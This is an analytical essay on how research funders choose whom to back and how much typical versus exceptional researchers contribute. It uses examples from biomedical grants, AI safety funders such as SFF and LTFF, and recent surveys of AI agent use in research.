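The best-known evidence for backing proven people comes from a 2011 study by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives American biomedical researchers long, flexible funding and tolerates early failure. They compared the institute's investigators with similar scientists on ordinary NIH grants. The institute's investigators published highly cited papers at a much higher rate and moved into new topics more often, but they also published more papers that drew few citations.

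That result supports giving proven people freedom, but it doesn't isolate the effect of concentrating money on them, because the investigators received more money, time and prestige together. The comparison also assumes that scientists with similar records were equally promising, but the institute's selectors may have seen qualities that records don't show. Nintil's *Grant peer review* considers this possibility as one explanation for why being female seemed about four times as predictive of selection as publishing a lot.

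Studies of grant size mostly support spreading money across more researchers. In 2013 Jean-Michel Fortin and David Currie found that Canadian scientists with larger grants had more impact, but less impact per dollar. In a 2023 study, Ryosuke Ohniwa, Kunio Takeyasu and Aiko Hibino counted how often Japanese life scientists worked on newly emerging topics. Those with larger grants did so more often, but the smallest grants, below 5 million yen a year (several tens of thousands of dollars), produced the most such work for the money. Programmes that gave small sums to varied researchers without outstanding records also did well.

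These results fit diminishing returns, but funders didn't choose the grant sizes at random. Researchers with small grants often have other income, which may account for part of the apparently high return on those grants. Working on an emerging topic is also a weak proxy for an important discovery. An AI safety funder whose grantees have no other salary should expect returns to fall more slowly than they did in Japan.

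### Lotteries, enthusiasts, pilots and prizes

If reviewers can't rank good proposals, funders could save effort with a modified lottery, in which reviewers remove the weak proposals and funders pick at random from the rest. Fang and colleagues recommend this for the top 20% of NIH applications, and New Zealand's Health Research Council already does it for one programme.

The NIH scores allow a rough estimate of how many citations would be lost by using a lottery. If there is money for half of the applications with scores up to 20, picking the half with the better scores gives about 16% more citations per grant than drawing lots, based on Fang and colleagues' slope, or about 8% more, based on the economists' comparison of similar applicants. A funder has to weigh that gain against the reviewing time a lottery would save. A lottery would also make it possible to test whether grants make a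 difference, because winners and losers would differ only by chance.

A lottery suits a funder who thinks reviewers' enthusiasm is mostly noise. A funder who thinks an unusual idea will often impress only one reviewer might instead fund any proposal that at least one reviewer loves. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposals are great, and each of three reviewers independently loves 30% of the great ones and 5% of the ordinary ones. If the funder requires one enthusiast, it backs about 13 great projects and 140 ordinary ones. If it requires two, it backs about four great projects and seven ordinary ones. With the first rule, the funder backs three times as many great projects but needs more than 13 times as much money. That rule makes sense for a funder with more money than good proposals, as long as failures are harmless.

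The only direct test is *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, which looked at 227 biomedical applications that won funding out of 2,063. Applications with better average scores received more citations, but those that divided the reviewers did not. However, the study hardly covers the most important cases, proposals that one reviewer loved and the others hated, because their average scores would rarely have been high enough to win funding.

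Funding in stages lets a funder see early results before committing most of the money. Suppose that 50 projects cost $1 million each and one will succeed, so that funding them all costs $50 million per success. The funder could instead start by giving each project $100,000 of its budget for a pilot. If a future success has an 80% chance of passing the pilot and a future failure has a 20% chance, the funder gives the remaining $900,000 to about 11 projects and spends about $18 million per success. If the pilots are uninformative and half of all projects pass, staging costs $55 million per success, which is more than funding every project in full. Staging therefore works best for projects where failure shows early, such as an experiment that might not run at all, and worst for ideas that others take years to appreciate.

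A funder can avoid forecasting by paying for results afterwards, but researchers need salaries in the meantime, so an employer or investor has to forecast instead. The funder also has to judge whether the results were good, and informed people still disagree about whether RLHF did more good than harm. Prizes can encourage harmful gambles. A project with a 10% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 90% chance of doing 20 units of harm does harm on average, but it attracts someone who would win a prize for success and lose nothing for failure.

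### How AI safety funders choose

Open Philanthropy set out its case for hits-based giving in 2016. It values a grant that would certainly prevent 500 deaths the same as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000, and is open to projects that are more than 90% likely to fail. It expects these riskier projects to do more good on average for three reasons. First, some risky philanthropic projects have had enormous effects, such as the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which helped to start the Green Revolution. Second, foundations can take more risk because they answer to neither voters nor shareholders. Third, venture capitalists, who face a similar problem, depend on a few big successes.

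The historical argument is the weakest of these, because people remember the gambles that paid off. Open Philanthropy acknowledges this but replies that it was not picking its examples from a huge number of philanthropists.

The foundation's more controversial claim is that some normal safeguards would rule out the best grants. It does not require strong evidence, follow expert opinion or expect to justify every decision fully in writing, and it accepts advice from staff members' friends, with disclosure. It tries to compensate by studying a field deeply, looking for the best counter-arguments and considering the worst plausible outcome as well as the best. These habits are sensible but hard for outsiders to check. A foundation that expects nine in ten grants to fail can have a long run of failures without learning whether its judgement is bad or it has just been unlucky.

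The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives individual evaluators more power. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round in which twelve recommenders advised the funder, Jaan Tallinn. Each recommender states how valuable additional money would be to each applicant at different levels of funding. For example, a recommender might value the first $100,000 for group A at 10 points per dollar, anything further for A at 2, and all money for group B at 5. That recommender's money would go to A until it had $100,000, and then to B. The recommenders discuss and revise their figures, and Tallinn decides how much weight to give each recommender. The process is meant to favour applicants whom at least one recommender is excited about over those whom everyone mildly likes.

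The 2025 round recommended $34.3 million, including about $29 million for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The six recommenders in the main track gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organizations, only $46,000, while the three in a smaller track gave it $1,561,000. An averaging process might have given it far less. But a small sum doesn't always reflect a low opinion of a project, because a recommender may expect someone else to fund it.

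Even under this system, the recommenders spread the money fairly widely. The nine largest of the 88 listed recommendations (about 10%) made up roughly 35% of the total, which is close to the top-10% share of a log-normal distribution with a σ of 0.9. The recommenders therefore behaved as if extra money for a group quickly became less valuable, or as if they couldn't tell which few groups would matter most.

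The fund also gives money in stages. Applicants can get a quick "speculation grant" before the full evaluation, and $6.15 million of the 2025 recommendations had already gone out this way. The full evaluation was sometimes less favourable. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, for example, had received $235,000, but the final recommendation was $85,000. The quick first stage gets money to projects sooner, but some grants are larger than they would have been under a slower process.

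### What became of early grants

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) provides the clearest count of outcomes. The Long-Term Future Fund makes mostly small grants to people working on risks to humanity's future, including AI. According to its *April 2019* report (2019), its grantmakers combined independent voting with discussion to reach a consensus. At least two years after the grants, Sempere searched the web for what the grantees had produced and judged it against what the fund could have expected.

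| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeded expectations | 6 (26%) | $178,500 (22%) |
| Met expectations | 5 (22%) | $147,250 (18%) |
| Fell somewhat short | 3 (13%) | $80,000 (10%) |
| Failed | 3 (13%) | $110,000 (14%) |
| Too little information to judge | 6 (26%) | $287,900 (36%) |
| All grants | 23 | $803,650 |

He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of conflicts of interest. He estimates a success rate of 30% to 40%, which is closer to the share of money that went to successful grants (41%) than to the share of grants that succeeded (48%). If all six grants with unknown outcomes succeeded, the second figure would rise to 74%. Some may well have, because several grantees with little online turned out to have unpublished or hard-to-find results when he followed up with them.

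Sempere found the rate disappointing at first, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. We can't tell from the rate alone, since a bold funder and a careless one can both fail half the time. A more useful finding is that people who had already done similar work did noticeably better. That favours paying people to continue work they have started, although this approach excludes those who can't afford to start without pay.

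The count also doesn't show whether the results were heavy-tailed, because grants were rated against expectations and not against each other. A small project that did slightly better than planned counts as much as one that changed the field. Robert Miles's $39,000 grant to make videos about AI alignment was in the top category because his average views per video grew from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere notes that the grant's value depends on whether the videos led viewers to become researchers or donors, or changed society in some other way, which nobody had measured. Some of the other grants, such as $50,000 for a community centre in Moscow, were not for AI safety.

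Nobody appears to have published a similar count for the field's more recent grants. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* defends the fund by describing its roles, such as supporting independent researchers and people changing careers. It also estimates that $1 million pays for about ten years of one person's work, but this doesn't measure what the work achieved.

Retrospectives would be more useful if grantmakers recorded each proposal's chance of success and the size of its best plausible result before deciding whether to fund it, and kept these records for rejected proposals too. Someone could later check whether the grants they rated at 10% succeeded about one time in ten. With a few hundred grants, this would test the grantmakers' judgement long before they had enough great successes to count.

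## What the median additional researcher contributes

Someone deciding whether to join AI safety has to forecast the value of their own work, often from a shorter track record than a grant applicant has. People who discuss this decision often confuse the median contributor's output, the average output across the field, and the difference one more person makes. These three quantities can differ widely in a heavy-tailed field. If contributions are log-normal, the median contributor produces 61% of the average at σ = 1 and 14% at σ = 2.

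If a newcomer knows only that they resemble the people already in the field, their expected contribution is the field's average rather than its median, even though they will probably contribute less than the average. At σ = 2, 37% of that expected contribution comes from the 1% chance of ending up in the top 1%.

Most newcomers know a little more than that from grades, work tests or a first project. The table shows a newcomer's expected contribution as a share of the field's average. It uses the earlier model, in which part of the spread in impact is foreseeable and the rest is luck, and keeps σ at 2.

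| Forecastable share of the variance | Signals one standard deviation below the median | Median signals | Signals one standard deviation above the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 82% | 154% |
| 25% | 22% | 61% | 165% |
| 50% | 9% | 37% | 151% |
| 100% | 2% | 14% | 100% |

If a quarter of the variance is forecastable, a newcomer with median signals should expect to contribute 61% of the mean. The 14% figure applies only to someone who can foresee that they will land exactly at the median.

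These figures don't measure the value of adding a person, because a field's progress may not grow in proportion to its size. If progress rises with the square root of the number of researchers, adding one average researcher to a field of 1,000 raises progress by about 0.05%, half of an average researcher's 0.1% share.

A newcomer's contribution also depends on what the person they displace does instead. Hiring a newcomer who would produce 10 units over a runner-up who would produce 8 adds only 2 units if the runner-up then leaves the field. If the runner-up instead produces 5 units in another safety job that would have stayed empty, the field gains 7. Adding a person can also reduce total output, for example when a fellow produces 3 units but takes up time in which their mentor would have produced 4.

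Even the most successful people have less impact if someone else would have done similar work in their place. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that success can be much more unequal than impact. If Facebook had not become the leading social network, MySpace would have, and Leibniz would have invented calculus without Newton.

### Whether science needs its ordinary researchers

Sociologists have long argued about how much great discoveries depend on ordinary ones. The Ortega hypothesis, named after the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, holds that major advances depend on a large amount of modest work. The Newton hypothesis holds that major advances depend on a few earlier advances, as in Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants. The Ecclesiastes hypothesis, named after the biblical book in which "time and chance" happen to everyone, holds that scientific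 advances result from chance.

Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested the Ortega hypothesis on physics in 1972. They took the most-cited paper by each of 84 physicists and looked at whose work it cited. Physicists at nine leading departments made up 21% of the profession but received 60% of the citations, about 5.6 times as many per person as physicists elsewhere. Those with at least one award made up 26% of physicists and received 70% of the citations. Less important papers also mainly cited elite physicists. The Coles tentatively concluded that physics might advance just as fast with fewer physicists.

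But 40% of the citations went to people outside the leading departments. The Coles replied that many other people could have done that work. Murray Gell-Mann, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on elementary particles, would have been hard to replace, but someone he cited once would not. Citation counts can't test this claim, because it is about what would have happened without certain people.

Better evidence on the value of additional people comes from a 1985 study by Stephen Cole and Garry Meyer, which followed physicists who became assistant professors between 1963 and 1975. Hiring first rose and then fell. If departments had hired weaker people while expanding, a smaller share of those hires should have gone on to write cited work, but the share hardly changed. Cole and Meyer concluded that their data did not support the 1972 suggestion. Still, 45% of those hired from 1963 to 1965 received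 no citations in 11 years. The study suggests that the additional physicists were about as good as the rest, but not that discoveries increased in proportion to the number of physicists.

Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, tested all three hypotheses on about 870,000 papers from 2003 and their 9.8 million references, ranking both by citations. If Ortega is right, highly cited and moderately cited papers should cite moderately cited work equally often. If Newton is right, highly cited papers should cite highly cited work more often than moderately cited papers do. If the chance hypothesis is right, there should be no pattern.

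The results favoured the Newton hypothesis in all four broad fields. The most-cited 1% of papers relied more on earlier papers in the top 1% than other papers did. The difference was large in the life and health sciences but much smaller in the social sciences and in the physical sciences, which include computer science.

To test whether authors simply cite papers that are already famous, Bornmann and colleagues repeated the analysis using only references to papers from 2002, which had little time to collect citations. They found nearly the same pattern, which makes that explanation less likely, although authors could still favour well-known names and journals.

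Fashion could also explain why top papers cite top work more often than the average paper does. Suppose there are two topics of equal size. In the popular one, 30% of every paper's references go to top papers, and in the other none do. If all the top papers are on the popular topic, 30% of their references go to top work, compared with 15% for the average paper, even though all papers on that topic cite top work at the same rate.

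Even a perfect version of the test would not show that science could do without its ordinary researchers. Bornmann and colleagues acknowledge that the top papers also cited many moderately cited papers, and that nobody knows whether the top papers could have made their contributions without them. Citations also miss much of what ordinary researchers do. They collect data, maintain tools and teach, and they repeat experiments, which can save others from building on a false result. MacRoberts and MacRoberts objected in 1986 that when a paper draws on ten earlier ones, later authors may cite only that paper, so the ten seem less important than they were.

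The Coles argued that teaching was no exception, because leading scientists mostly train each other's successors. For example, 80% of American Nobel laureates had doctorates from nine universities. But those universities also attract many of the best students, so the figure doesn't show how much their teaching matters.

### Recruiting many people or a few

Nobody has run tests like these on AI safety, where the argument is mainly about whom to recruit. In an earlier public debate with Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, Ngo favoured a broad community with a "default" path into useful work. He argued that some people would do well in a PhD on AI safety but could not teach themselves research from scratch, and that others could run an excellent policy group but not a start-up. Pace preferred a narrower and more committed community.

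Ngo has since changed his mind about recruitment. He writes that he used to doubt, at a gut level, that impact was heavy-tailed, and thought early safety thinkers had been lucky to be so right about AI. He now thinks they were unusually good. He no longer wants to recruit many people and hope that something comes of it, and wants to reach the very best people directly. He thinks people who need a softened message, or need to see others join first, can rarely think clearly about the subject. He admits that he once needed a lot of that kind of reassurance himself, but says he was lucky in the people he met.

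Some readers disagreed. One reported that about a dozen people who attended the same college between 2017 and 2020 now work full-time in AI safety, far more than from other colleges at the same university. This suggests that early entry depended partly on who people knew. Another agreed that a few people produce most of the progress but still favoured spreading the ideas widely, because finding the best people is expensive and error-prone. That reader had hosted about 60 people at retreats and thought only two understood the core ideas about alignment well.

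The standing of the early thinkers is weak evidence about later recruits, because those thinkers have had more time to develop their ideas and chose many of the questions by which people now judge newcomers. Targeted outreach works only if recruiters can identify the best people. If a quarter of the variance can be forecast, as in the earlier example, a recruiter who approached only the most promising 1% would miss about seven in eight of the eventual top 1%.

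### The median researcher problem

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gives a reason to think that adding typical researchers could make a field worse. He argues that researchers near the median largely determine which ideas spread, because there are so many of them. If most people in a field understand statistics poorly, badly analysed papers can become popular even though the best researchers see the flaws. He calls this the median researcher problem and concludes that a small community of unusually competent people can outperform a whole field.

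In a hypothetical field of 20 experts and 80 typical researchers, each person shares one of two papers, one sound and one flawed. All 20 experts and 30 of the typical researchers share the sound paper, while the other 50 share the flawed one, so the papers tie at 50 each. If 80 more typical researchers join and split the same way, the flawed paper wins by 100 to 80, even though nobody has become less competent.

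Readers who replied to Wentworth questioned almost every step of the argument. Several thought that typical researchers often follow the best ones. In the example, if a fifth of those who prefer the flawed paper copied the experts instead, the sound paper would win by 100 to 80. Others pointed out that influence is unequal, because a few people train many of the students and write many of the prominent papers. One recalled a researcher who knew, before psychology's replication crisis, that their work had shaky foundations but thought this was how the field operated. In such a case, better incentives would help more than cleverer researchers. Some readers also distrusted the argument because it ended by praising the community in which it appeared.

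The most useful reply to Wentworth's argument is that in engineering, people can see whether a machine works, so good ideas can succeed even if most engineers could not have produced them. The problem is worse where only a good researcher can recognize good research. This is true of parts of AI safety, because nobody can directly observe whether a method has reduced the risk of catastrophe. Research on resisting jailbreaks gets much faster feedback. Wentworth's argument is therefore a better reason for caution about adding people to speculative topics than to topics with reliable tests. He offers little evidence of how large the effect is, and says he believes in it mostly because of how he has seen people decide which research to share.

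### How typical researchers can add more than their own papers

New researchers can become supervisors. Suppose a median researcher at σ = 1 produces 0.61 units a year, where 1 is the average, and also mentors eight average people. If this makes each of them 20% more productive, mentoring adds 1.6 units a year, far more than the researcher's own work. But this gain depends on typical researchers supervising well. After the dismissals in Nazi Germany, students did worse in departments that had lost strong professors, so a mediocre mentor may add much less.

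More people can also try more approaches. If each independent project has a 2% chance of solving a problem, the eleventh project raises the chance that at least one succeeds by 1.6 percentage points, but the 101st raises it by only 0.3. Additional researchers therefore add the most on neglected approaches, and much less if they all test versions of the same idea.

A typical researcher can also free an exceptional one from routine work. Suppose a star produces 100 units of impact a year and spends a tenth of their time maintaining software. If a colleague takes this over and the star uses the time equally well, the star produces about 11 more units, perhaps ten times what the colleague would have achieved alone. Such help is worth more when the tail is heavier, but a second helper adds nothing once the star has no routine work left to hand over.

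### What people close to AI research estimate

The few numerical estimates of how much researchers differ are opinions, and they concern AI capabilities research, not safety research. One is an input to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will automate coding and reach superintelligence. This estimate, which draws on a survey of 12 people, is that a top researcher's taste in choosing experiments is about 3.7 times as valuable as the median researcher's.

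In discussion of the model, the top researcher is assumed to be three standard deviations above the median, which makes σ equal to ln(3.7)/3, or about 0.44. The top 1% would then account for only 2.9% of total taste, and the median researcher would have 91% of the average. One reader objected that the best people set the direction for a whole laboratory, so their taste matters more than an average across staff implies. A member of the project agreed that a different method would be better but said a faithful version would be complicated.

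A forum commenter estimated that the top researchers at an AI company are 10 to 50 times as valuable as the weakest colleague in good standing, excluding once-in-a-career insights. This ratio compares the two extremes, so the tail is less heavy than it may suggest. If the extremes are the 99th and 1st percentiles, σ is between 0.5 and 0.84, and the median researcher produces 70% to 88% of the average.

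Another commenter built a rough model to estimate what share of AI researchers would have to quit to halve the speed of progress over the next year. If they left at random and nobody replaced them, the central estimate was 94%, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 85% to 99%. The share is high partly because the model assumes that growing computing power would keep driving progress, and partly because small groups duplicate less work.

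If progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power 0.25, cutting that number to a sixteenth halves progress. An additional average researcher would contribute a quarter of the current average share per researcher. With the spread implied by the 10-to-50 range, an additional median researcher would contribute about a fifth of that share.

These estimates are hard to reconcile with other views in the same discussion. One person, who said they had no relevant knowledge, guessed that losing the best 100 of about 25,000 employees at the large American companies would halve progress. Even if progress were proportional to total contributions, those 100 people would have to account for half of the total, which requires a σ of about 2.7. Another person thought that a few dozen people were responsible for most of each company's success. People who follow the same industry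 therefore disagree about whether the median researcher contributes most of what the average researcher does or only a few percent of it.

The figures might not apply to AI safety. The field has fewer people per open question, so a newcomer may duplicate less work. It also has few mentors per trainee, which could reduce the value of adding another trainee.

### Whether AI agents widen the gap

AI agents could change how much researchers differ. If a researcher's output is taste multiplied by skill at carrying out experiments, with σ at 0.44 for taste and 0.8 for skill, the top 1% produce about 8% of the total. If agents carried out everyone's experiments equally well, only taste would differ, and that share would fall to 2.9%. But if people with better taste also ran proportionally more agents, their advantage would count twice, and the share would be about 7%. If agents simply multiplied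 everyone's output by the same amount, the ratios between researchers would not change.

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and about 3 times as fast. People who used AI more, or had more experience with it, reported larger gains in value. These differences could widen gaps between users, but people who benefit more from AI also have more reason to use it. The survey didn't measure research ability, so it can't show whether strong or weak researchers gained more.

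The largest reported gains are doubtful. METR examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more measures. It could see public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and its own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. METR (2026) separately estimated that seven of its technical staff completed the tasks they gave Claude Code 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without it, but it treats these figures as upper limits on the real benefit.

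Controlled trials can miss large gains from AI. METR (2026) paid developers $50 an hour for a trial that required them to do half of their tasks without AI. Many of those who expected the most from AI refused to join, and 30% to 50% of those who took part held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. If a few people gain far more than the rest, the average from such a trial could easily miss their gains.

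AI use is very unequal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that in mid-August the company's median researcher had agent usage worth more than $600 a day at list prices, while the researcher at the 90th percentile had more than $7,000. If usage is log-normal, this gap implies a σ of about 1.9, and the top 10% of users account for about three quarters of the total. But usage is a poor proxy for results, because an expensive agent may be working on a bad idea. The company also counts managers and people who build research infrastructure as researchers.

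By October, median use had reached $2,400 a day, according to OpenAI's follow-up report in November. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the top users at up to $23,000. This figure may not be the 90th percentile, so the two reports don't show whether the gap has narrowed.

Agents have improved quickly at work that a typical researcher might do. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) cites the November report's estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers also changed what they delegated, which may explain part of the rise. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

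In the same report, the median respondent of 101 said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If they let the weakest people go, and the team had the spread implied by the 10-to-50 range, the team would lose only 14% to 23% of its output.

AI agents weaken the argument that typical researchers add value by freeing the best ones from routine work. At OpenAI, fewer people now attend the sessions where colleagues help with failing experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. Choosing what to work on remains mostly a human task. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output in September, and researchers still criticized the agents' judgement in November. So for now, agents probably increase the advantage of people with good research taste, especially if they can supervise many agents at once.

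That advantage may not last. One OpenAI researcher expressed "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas. That edge may already be small on some safety problems, since experienced researchers' ideas did not help the agents in Anthropic's study of known alignment failures.

More output from agents also creates more work for people who can check it. OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model on October 6. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Careful checking does not require the best research taste in the field, so a typical newcomer to AI safety may soon contribute more by testing agents' results than by writing their own papers.
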